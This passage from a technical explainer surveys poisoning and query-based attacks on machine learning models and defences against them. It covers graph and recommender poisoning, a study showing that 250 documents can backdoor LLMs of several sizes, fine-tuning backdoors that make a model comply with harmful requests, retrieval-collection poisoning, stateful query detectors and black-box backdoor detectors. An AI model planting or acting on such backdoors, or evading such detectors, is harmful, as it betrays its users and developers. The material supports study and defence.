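The table gives the accuracy of a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph classifier, on three citation graphs. The attacker added fake nodes numbering 1% or 10% of the real ones. FGA is a gradient-based attack.

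| Graph | No poison | Random links, 1% | NIPA, 1% | Random links, 10% | FGA, 10% | NIPA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 77.3% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 66.9% | 62.0% |
| Cora-ML | 85.4% | 84.0% | 79.0% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 69.8% |
| PubMed | 85.6% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 77.0% | 75.5% | 69.0% |

Search clearly improved on random links here, but NIPA's lead over FGA is weaker evidence that search works better than gradients. FGA was designed to change links between existing nodes, so Sun and colleagues had to adapt it, and the adapted version did slightly worse than random links on Cora-ML. NIPA also chose its fake nodes' labels, while the other attacks used random ones. With random labels, NIPA still did better than FGA on all three graphs at 10%, but slightly worse on Citeseer at 1%.

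NIPA's rewards came from a classifier that the attacker trained. The attacker can therefore evaluate each trial without feedback from the victim, provided that they have the graph and can train a similar model on it.

Researchers still use reinforcement learning to inject fake nodes. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) targets chosen nodes instead of trying to lower overall accuracy. The attack always links each fake node to its target first, then uses a learned policy to choose any further links.

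### Searching on a copy

An attacker who gets no feedback from the victim can search on a surrogate and hope that the poison transfers. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) takes this approach with LOKI, a reinforcement learning attack on systems that predict the next item a user will want. Real recommenders are huge, slow to train and hard to access, so LOKI's agent trains on a simulator.

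Even a simulator takes time to retrain, so LOKI estimates the effect of each fake sample with an influence function. The function uses derivatives at the current weights to predict how the trained weights would shift if a sample were added. In the earlier example with one weight, the clean values 1, 2 and 3 give a weight of 2. Adding a value p shifts the weight by (p − 2)/4, while the influence function predicts (p − 2)/3. For p = 10, the true shift is 2 and the prediction is 2.67. With 3,000 clean samples, the true and predicted shifts would be almost the same.

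Influence functions can poorly predict a sample's effect on a neural network if the sample changes the weights a lot. They also require gradients from the surrogate, so LOKI is gradient-free only with respect to the victim. In tests on two datasets and four recommendation models, LOKI promoted the target items better than existing methods.

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) uses a surrogate without reinforcement learning. The attacker trains a "poison model" to imitate the target recommender, uses it to predict each fake user's ratings, and chooses which items that user rates based on the predictions.

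The four reinforcement learning attacks get their feedback in different ways, but none of the tests described here involved a live service.

| Attack | Source of the reward | Victims in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonRec | Recommendations after each injection | Eight algorithms, four datasets |
| DRLAttack, black-box version | Lists shown to spy accounts | Recommenders trained on public datasets |
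| LOKI | A simulator with estimated effects | Four models, two datasets |
| NIPA | A classifier trained by the attacker | A graph network, three datasets |

### How much transfer costs

How well poison transfers to another model depends heavily on the kind of poison. The clean-label poison in *Witches' Brew* lost more than four-fifths of its effect when the victim used VGG11 instead of a ResNet-18, whereas LADDER's triggers lost almost none of theirs on any architecture tested.

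These results suggest that an attacker who relies on transfer may lose most of the benefit of a search in the cases where a search matters most. A trigger that almost any network can learn transfers well, but a simple trigger then works nearly as well as an optimised one. Clean-label poison aimed at one photograph does need careful optimisation, but this makes it less effective on models other than the one used to make it. Using several surrogates can recover much of that loss, and two attacks on image classifiers are too few to establish a rule.

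### Fixed triggers since BadNets

BadNets, the 2017 attack that used a small patch on relabelled images, involved no search for a trigger. It worked mainly because of the relabelling. If every image with the patch has the same label, the network can easily learn to predict that label from the patch, whatever the patch looks like.

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* classifies most backdoor attacks as "data modification", in which the attacker can change the inputs and the labels or invent whole samples. An attacker with that much control rarely needs a better trigger to make the backdoor work, but may still want one that is harder to see or that survives image processing. Those were the main gains from the LADDER search.

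### The 250-document study

The same question applies to language models on a much larger scale. Their developers collect training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research mostly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, used 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a training set of 260 billion, and even more for a larger model trained on more text.

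Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of data. This made 24 combinations, and they ran each with three random seeds, for 72 models.

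Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. Neither the phrase nor the tokens were optimised. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability of each token. A perplexity of 50 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They compared the perplexity of the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

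The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. The last column is approximate and comes from a chart Anthropic published with the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
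| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the largest share of poison but the weakest backdoor. With 500 poisoned documents, all four model sizes ended between about 355 and 460. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data. This may be because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution.

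Souly and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate directly. They trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. At rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. Packing many of them into one training batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data.

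The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When the number of poisoned samples stayed the same, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack's success. The researchers found the same for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. They supplied the whole dataset, so the test doesn't show that an outsider could get poisoned samples into someone else's dataset.

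### What the study leaves open

The pretraining tests covered only two simple behaviours, producing gibberish and switching languages. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that insert vulnerabilities into code or bypass safety training, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, by an amount that depended on how the researchers inserted it.

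*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies more ambitious backdoors, in models that act as agents, and follows them through several stages of later training. Some of its tests use a poisoning rate of 0.1%. In a test of writing computer commands, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's output on ordinary requests after this training. This shows that the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, but not how few documents an attacker would need.

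The figure of 250 also applies only to backdoors. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has to affect its behaviour on all text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how that kind of damage depends on the poisoning rate, and measures the damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. If poison raises perplexity from 20 to 21, for example, the damage is 0.05.

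### What a search could add

A simple backdoor in a language model meets neither condition for a search. Training the 13-billion-parameter model once would take about 19 months on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The attacker can't easily repeat that for each candidate, and the developer doesn't retrain from scratch every day, as the operator of a recommender might. At best, a search would reduce the number of documents needed below 250, which would save little work because 250 documents are easy to write.

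Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the training data at all. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Searching for more effective wording doesn't help get a page into the data, unless the wording gets the page past a filter.

Filters could stop simple poison, because documents full of random tokens are easy to spot. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 attack that teaches a model responses to particular prompts that never appear in its training data, so a developer can't find them by searching that data. That attack uses gradients to optimise its poison. A gradient-free attacker would need many measurements from a surrogate model to do the same, and the poison would then have to transfer to the target model.

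### Results under equal conditions

Comparisons of poisoning attacks depend on what researchers hold constant. Attacks seem less practical as models grow if the percentage of poison is fixed, because a larger training set then requires more poisoned documents, but they look no harder if the number of poisoned documents is fixed. Souly and colleagues point out that the 2024 study trained models of every size on the same amount of data, so it could not show what happens when the data grows with the model, as it does in practice.

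Attacks that make different assumptions are also hard to compare. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) left NIPA out of its tests because NIPA's designers had not released their code and the attack would have needed substantial redesign for the new setting. In 2025, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still called for standard benchmarks. To show that a search is worthwhile, such a benchmark would need to include unoptimised poison with the same number of samples and count the training runs and feedback each search uses.

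### Poisoning a collection of documents

Each trial again takes little compute if the attacker poisons the documents that a model looks up instead of the data it learns from. Many chatbots retrieve relevant passages from a stored collection and base their answers on them. A typical retriever turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and selects the passages whose lists have the largest inner products with the question's. If the question is (0.8, 0.6), a genuine passage at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and an attacker's passage at (1, 0) scores 0.80. If the attacker rewords the passage so that its list becomes (0.8, 0.6), its score rises to 1.00 and it ranks first.

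Passages consist of discrete words, and Dong and colleagues list them among the objects that suit evolutionary search. DIGA uses a genetic algorithm to poison collections of passages used for retrieval. This is a borderline case of poisoning because it changes the stored documents but not the model's weights. Testing a new wording therefore takes a retrieval query instead of a training run, so the computation needed is closer to that of an evasion attack. The effect lasts only while the passage stays in the collection, whereas a backdoor learned in training remains in the weights after the poisoned data is gone.

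## How can these attacks be resisted, and how do defenders use the same methods?

A gradient-free attack depends on many informative outputs from the model, so most defences make each output less informative or make queries riskier to send. Adversarial training instead leaves fewer inputs that fool the model. Defenders also use gradient-free searches to look for backdoors in models whose weights they can't see.

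### Rounding or withholding scores

Rounding a model's scores hides the effect of the tiny input changes that gradient estimation usually needs, but an attacker can still make progress with larger changes, such as those in Square Attack. If darkening one pixel lowers the probability of "cat" by 0.001, a score rounded to two decimals will usually stay the same, but ten such changes that together lower the probability by 0.01 will alter the rounded score.

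If the service returns no scores, the attacker has to use a label-only method. In 2018 that typically took millions of queries, but label-only attacks have improved greatly since. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that in untargeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, RayS needed a median of 328 queries to reach a median L-infinity change of 8 brightness levels out of 255. Withholding scores is therefore a weak defence against untargeted attacks, and it deprives honest users of useful information, such as a moderator who wants to review the doubtful cases first.

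### Adding noise

A defender can also add random noise to the scores, which makes it harder for an attacker to compare the scores of two similar images. Suppose one image scores 0.001 lower than another, and the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score. If the attacker queries each image n times and averages the results, the standard error of the difference is 0.01 × √(2/n).

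| Queries per image | Standard error of the difference | Chance of ranking the images correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0141 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.0020 | 69% |
| 200 | 0.0010 | 84% |
| 800 | 0.0005 | 98% |

An attacker who compares two images with one query each does little better than chance. For the true difference to equal two standard errors, the attacker needs 800 queries per image, or 1,600 per comparison. With 800 times as many queries, SimBA's median would rise from 582 to about 470,000.

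In practice the attacker would need fewer repeats, because a search can make progress even if many of its choices are wrong. The number of repeats is inversely proportional to the square of the score difference, so a change that moves the score by 0.01 needs only eight queries per image. Noise is therefore most effective against attacks that take small steps.

A defender can stop the attacker from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by deriving it from the image itself, so that the same image always gets the same answer. But the attacker can then average over slightly different images, which gradient estimation already does.

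When a defender adds noise to the input, the model classifies a slightly different image each time, so its average answer reflects the blurred loss that random-direction methods already estimate. The adversarial image must also fool the model under most draws of the noise, which may require a larger change to the image. Noise strong enough to hinder an attack can also cause errors on ordinary images. An attacker who has the model's weights can average gradients over many draws, as Athalye and colleagues did.

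### Recognising similar queries

Attackers usually send long runs of nearly identical images, which honest users rarely do. A stateful defence keeps a record of past queries and looks for such runs. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, proposed a version fast enough to check each new image against a large record. For a CIFAR-10 image, it works as follows:

1. Round each of the 3,072 pixel values to a coarse scale with steps of 50 brightness levels.
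2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. Combine each window with a secret random value, called a salt, and compute a one-way hash, a number from which nobody can feasibly recover the window.
4. Keep the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. Flag the image if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any earlier image.

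A typical probe in natural evolution strategies changes a pixel value by about a fifth of a brightness level. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 0.4% of them cross a rounding threshold and about 92% of the windows stay the same, so the fingerprints match closely. A full L-infinity change of 0.05 would alter almost every window. The defence therefore relies on the small steps between queries, not on the similarity between the original and the finished adversarial image.

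Li and colleagues tested five attacks, including Parsimonious, which they call ECO. The table shows the share of each attack's queries that Blacklight flagged and the average number of queries before it first detected the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: flagged | CIFAR-10: first detection | ImageNet: flagged | ImageNet: first detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 98.4% | 2 | 97.6% | 3 |
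| NES, labels only | 98.4% | 2 | 95.2% | 6 |
| Parsimonious | 99.6% | 2 | 99.9% | 2 |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 28 | 94.9% | 48 |
| HopSkipJump | 96.4% | 6 | 98.3% | 7 |

Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. When the defender rejected each flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

Rejecting queries works better than banning accounts, because an attacker can continue from a new account. An earlier detector, proposed in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), clears its record after each detection on the assumption that the defender will ban the account. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, it flagged less than 2% of the queries, and persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

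False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1%, but a service with a million honest queries a day could still reject up to 1,000 of them. Lowering the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised the rate to 0.74%, or 7,400 rejections a day. These rates were measured on standard image collections, whereas real users may upload bursts of photographs or frames from one video. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these defences and studies how the trade-off with false alarms affects an attack's progress.

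Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how Blacklight works, the strongest of whom knew everything except the salt. Blacklight still detected every successful attack when attackers added noise to their queries or rotated them. An attacker using HopSkipJump who waited for the record to be cleared each day would have needed about three years. But with a perturbation budget of 0.2, four times the usual, Blacklight detected only 40% of HopSkipJump and Boundary attacks. It also detected only 81% of simulated PGD attacks with perfect gradients, which needed about three queries each.

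The tests with noisy and rotated queries also measured only whether Blacklight detected an attack, not what share of the attack's queries it flagged. That share matters more if the defender wants to stop the attack by rejecting queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) indicates that adaptive attacks have since weakened stateful detectors.

A stateful defence can't stop a transfer attack that sends a single image. It also doesn't help if the defender never sees the queries. Suya and colleagues note that an attacker may have the model on their own hardware, with its weights encrypted, and query it without limit.

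### The cost of a flagged query

Most research counts every query equally, but some queries cost the attacker much more than others. If somebody tries to get a banned image past a social network's filter, an upload that the filter accepts costs almost nothing. One that it flags may get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure the cost of an attack as

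cost = Q · c₀ + F · c₁

where Q is the total number of queries, F is the number that the model flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c₁ is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. Here "flagged" means that the classifier itself labels the image as bad, not that a detector such as Blacklight recognises an attack.

Both numbers come from untargeted attacks on ImageNet, with the image's original class as the banned one. They are medians for reaching a median L2 distance of 10 or a median L-infinity distance of 8/255.

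| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 |

At least half the queries were flagged in every case, because the attacks search along the decision boundary and keep landing on both sides of it. If a platform closed an account after ten flagged uploads, attacking one image would use up 25 accounts with RayS and 96 with the L2 version of HopSkipJump.

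Attackers can also adapt to having their queries flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but some of the new versions need far more queries in total. One needs 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries, so it makes sense only if avoiding one flagged query is worth making roughly 1,000 unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) instead looks for the mix of the two that burdens the attacker least. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues, however, that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

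Defenders partly control how difficult an attack is by using rate limits, suspensions and human review. Harsher penalties deter attackers more, but they also do more harm when the filter flags an innocent user's photograph.

### Making adversarial examples rarer

Hiding scores, adding noise and detecting queries leave the model's mistakes in place and make them harder to find. Adversarial training tries to remove them. Instead of minimising the loss on the training images, the developer minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within the budget:

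minimise over θ the average of max L(h(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights of the classifier h. The developer approximates the inner maximum with PGD. With ten PGD steps, each training update needs 11 forward and backward passes instead of one, so training takes about 11 times as much computation.

Suppose all 100 test images have an adversarial example within the budget on an ordinary model, but only 50 do on an adversarially trained one. Adding noise to the ordinary model might make the search 800 times longer, but an attacker with enough time could still succeed on all 100 images. On the adversarially trained model, the attacker could not succeed on more than 50 with any number of queries. The earlier CIFAR-10 comparison fits this distinction, since Square Attack succeeded far less often on the adversarially trained network even with three times as many queries. The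 protection from adversarial training also remains if the weights leak, so white-box attacks are a fair test of it.

A defender can combine the two approaches. Li and colleagues suggest pairing Blacklight with adversarial training against transfer attacks, which Blacklight can't detect.

### Keeping poison out of the training data

The most direct defence against poisoning is to control where the data comes from, which limits how many samples an attacker can contribute. LFBA, for example, usually failed on CIFAR-10 when it had only 50 poisoned images. Limiting the percentage of the data that each contributor can supply is less useful for language models, because 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor at every model size tested. The developer would need to limit the number of documents per source instead. With a limit of ten, the attacker would need 25 sources that appear unrelated.

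Filtering removes suspicious samples before the final training run. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, activation clustering. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records its internal activations for every image labelled "dog", and groups the images by those activations. The model labels real dogs and patched otters "dog" for different reasons, so they tend to fall into separate groups. To evade the filter, the attacker needs poisoned images that resemble clean ones in their activations as well as their appearance.

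A defender can also limit what the attacker learns from retraining. If a recommender updates weekly instead of daily, an attacker who waits for each update gets 52 trials a year instead of 365. If the company also holds new clicks back from training for a random number of days, the attacker can't easily tell which batch changed the rankings. Both measures make recommendations slower to reflect real changes in taste. The attacks on recommenders described earlier were tested on simulated victims, so they don't show how much delay a live service would need.

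Limits on ordinary queries can also protect training data. RAMP needs a malware detector's scores and at least 320,000 queries to poison 1% of the training set. Withholding the scores would remove the signal that guides its genetic algorithm, and with a limit of 100 queries per account per day, a single account would need at least 3,200 days to complete the search.

### Searching for a trigger without the weights

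Defenders also use gradient-free search. Dong and colleagues describe evolutionary searches for better training data, network designs and safeguards, and systems in which attacks and defences evolve against each other. The defensive use closest to the attacks themselves is searching a trained model for a hidden trigger.

Neural Cleanse, which LADDER evaded, does this with gradients. For each class t, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to t:

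minimise Σ L(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + β · ‖m‖₁

The mask m is 1 for pixels under the patch and 0 elsewhere, Δ is the pattern on the patch, and β sets the penalty for large patches. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

*Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks With Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) solves a similar problem without access to the model's weights. Its method, B3D, uses natural evolution strategies to estimate gradients from the model's scores, and the only data it needs is a set of clean images. Natural evolution strategies can handle an on-or-off mask because the defender can adjust the probability that each pixel is covered, rather than adjusting the mask directly. The researchers report that B3D was effective against various backdoor attacks in tests on hundreds of models.

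### AEVA

B3D can't work if the service returns only labels. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) addresses that case, assuming that the defender has 40 clean images per class. Searching for a trigger with labels alone is difficult because a random patch hardly ever changes the label, so it gives no guidance. *AEVA* instead searches for an ordinary adversarial change that moves images into class t, starting close to the decision boundary and estimating gradients from labels.

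This change is usually spread across the image if class t has no backdoor, but tends to concentrate where the trigger goes if it has one. The defender rescales the change so that its absolute values sum to 1 and records the largest value, or peak. The defender then takes the highest peak over many images, because 47% of the peaks for backdoored classes were no larger than those for clean classes. If peaks for different images were independent, the chance that six peaks for a backdoored class would all be this small would be 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

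The last step is to check whether one class stands out. Suppose the highest peaks for five classes are 3%, 4%, 5%, 4% and 20%. The median is 4%, and the median distance from it is 1 percentage point. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, giving 1.4826 percentage points. The fifth class is 16 points above the median, or about 10.8 times this scaled distance, well above AEVA's threshold of 4.

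Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three datasets. It detected 91.7% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. It correctly classified as clean 95.4% of the clean models on CIFAR-10, 97.5% on CIFAR-100 and 99.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. If backdoors are rare, however, most alarms could be false. At the CIFAR-10 rates, if one in 100 models had a backdoor, testing 10,000 models would produce about 92 correct alarms and 455 false ones.

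Guo and colleagues consider attackers who adapt by using a large trigger or several target classes. Both weaken the detection method, because a large trigger spreads out the change and several backdoored classes no longer stand out from the rest. But the researchers argue that such backdoors are also easier to notice.

### DeBackdoor

Popovic and colleagues start from a developer who has received a model from an untrusted supplier. They make four assumptions:

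- The developer must check the model before anyone uses it.
- They have a few clean images but not the training data.
- They have only this one model and can't train others for comparison.
- They can run the model but can't see its weights or gradients.

DeBackdoor also needs class probabilities and a list of trigger types to look for, such as patches, blended patterns and image warping. Each type defines a search space, which for a patch consists of its position, size, shape and pattern.

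The natural objective is the attack success rate, but this changes only when an image changes label. DeBackdoor replaces it with a smooth version, called cASR. For each image with the trigger added, let d be the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. The score is the average of

1 / (1 + exp(−λd))

where λ controls how sharply the score changes around d = 0. In this invented example, λ is 10 and only the third image gets the target label.

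| Trigger | d for three images | Success rate | cASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | −0.20, −0.10, +0.30 | 33% | 0.45 |
| New | −0.05, −0.02, +0.30 | 33% | 0.59 |

The success rate shows no difference, but cASR shows that the new trigger is closer to fooling the model on the first two images. (The paper recommends λ = 0.6. With probabilities, this would keep every score between 0.35 and 0.65, although the paper reports scores up to 99.9%, so the experiments probably used a different scale.)

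The developer runs this loop for each trigger type and each possible target class:

1. Start with a random trigger.
2. Change it slightly, for example by moving the patch or altering one of its pixels.
3. Add the old and new triggers to 32 clean images, run the model, and calculate both cASR scores.
4. Keep the new trigger if its score is higher. If it is lower, keep it with a probability that falls with the temperature.
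5. Lower the temperature and return to step 2, for up to 10,000 steps.
6. Report a backdoor if the best score for any class exceeds 95%.

This is simulated annealing in the usual sense, unlike LFBA's published algorithm. At step k of s, the temperature is ε/(k + ε) − ε/(s + ε). If ε is 100 and s is 10,000, the temperature falls from 0.98 at the first step to 0.49 at step 100, 0.08 at step 1,000 and zero at the end.

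### How well DeBackdoor detects triggers

The main test used 2,000 clean and backdoored models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. The models included convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and vision transformers trained on traffic signs (GTSRB). The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

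DeBackdoor scored 1.0 on all four datasets for blended triggers and on three of the four for patch triggers. It scored 0.9 for patches on MNIST because some triggers were 10 pixels wide on a 28-pixel-wide image. A patch that size can change the digit itself, so the search also finds "triggers" in clean models. Overall, DeBackdoor did better than AEVA, B3D and all 39 competition entries.

Popovic and colleagues trained another 1,700 models to compare DeBackdoor with detectors that need more access. The table gives the share of backdoored models that DeBackdoor detected. Some backdoors affected images of any class, and others affected only images of one class.

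| Data | Patch, any class | Blended, any class | Filter, any class | Patch, one class | Blended, one class | Filter, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 76% | 74% |
| ImageNet-R | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

ImageNet-R here means a set of 20 ImageNet classes. At most 4% of clean models were flagged in any test. FreeEagle, which inspects the weights, scored higher on GTSRB's one-class filters, at 84%. Most of the other detectors' figures came from an earlier paper.

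Tests on a further 1,700 models covered four more complex attacks. DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.0 on all three datasets for two of them: WaNet, which warps the image, and LIRA, which adds a different noise pattern to each image. But when LIRA used one target class, the 95% threshold would have passed many backdoored models as clean, because their average scores were 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on GTSRB. Clean models averaged no more than 16%, so a lower threshold would have separated the two groups. A developer with only one model can't compare the groups, and has to choose a threshold for each trigger type in advance.

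Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software because it may miss types of trigger that aren't on its list. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about it and designed a trigger to evade its search. The competition's backdoors were designed to make infected models look statistically normal, which is a more general precaution than evading DeBackdoor's search.

The search took about a minute per class on one GPU for the larger competition models, so a developer who can run the model locally needs little compute. But 10,000 steps with 32 images take at least 320,000 queries per class, even if the developer stores the current trigger's score. At Clarifai's old rate, those queries would cost about 770 dollars per class.

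An outside inspector of an online service faces the same obstacles as an attacker. If the service withholds scores, the inspector can't use B3D or DeBackdoor. A service running Blacklight would probably reject most of DeBackdoor's queries, because they reuse the same 32 images with slightly different patches. The service's owner would have to exempt the inspector from these defences or run the search internally.
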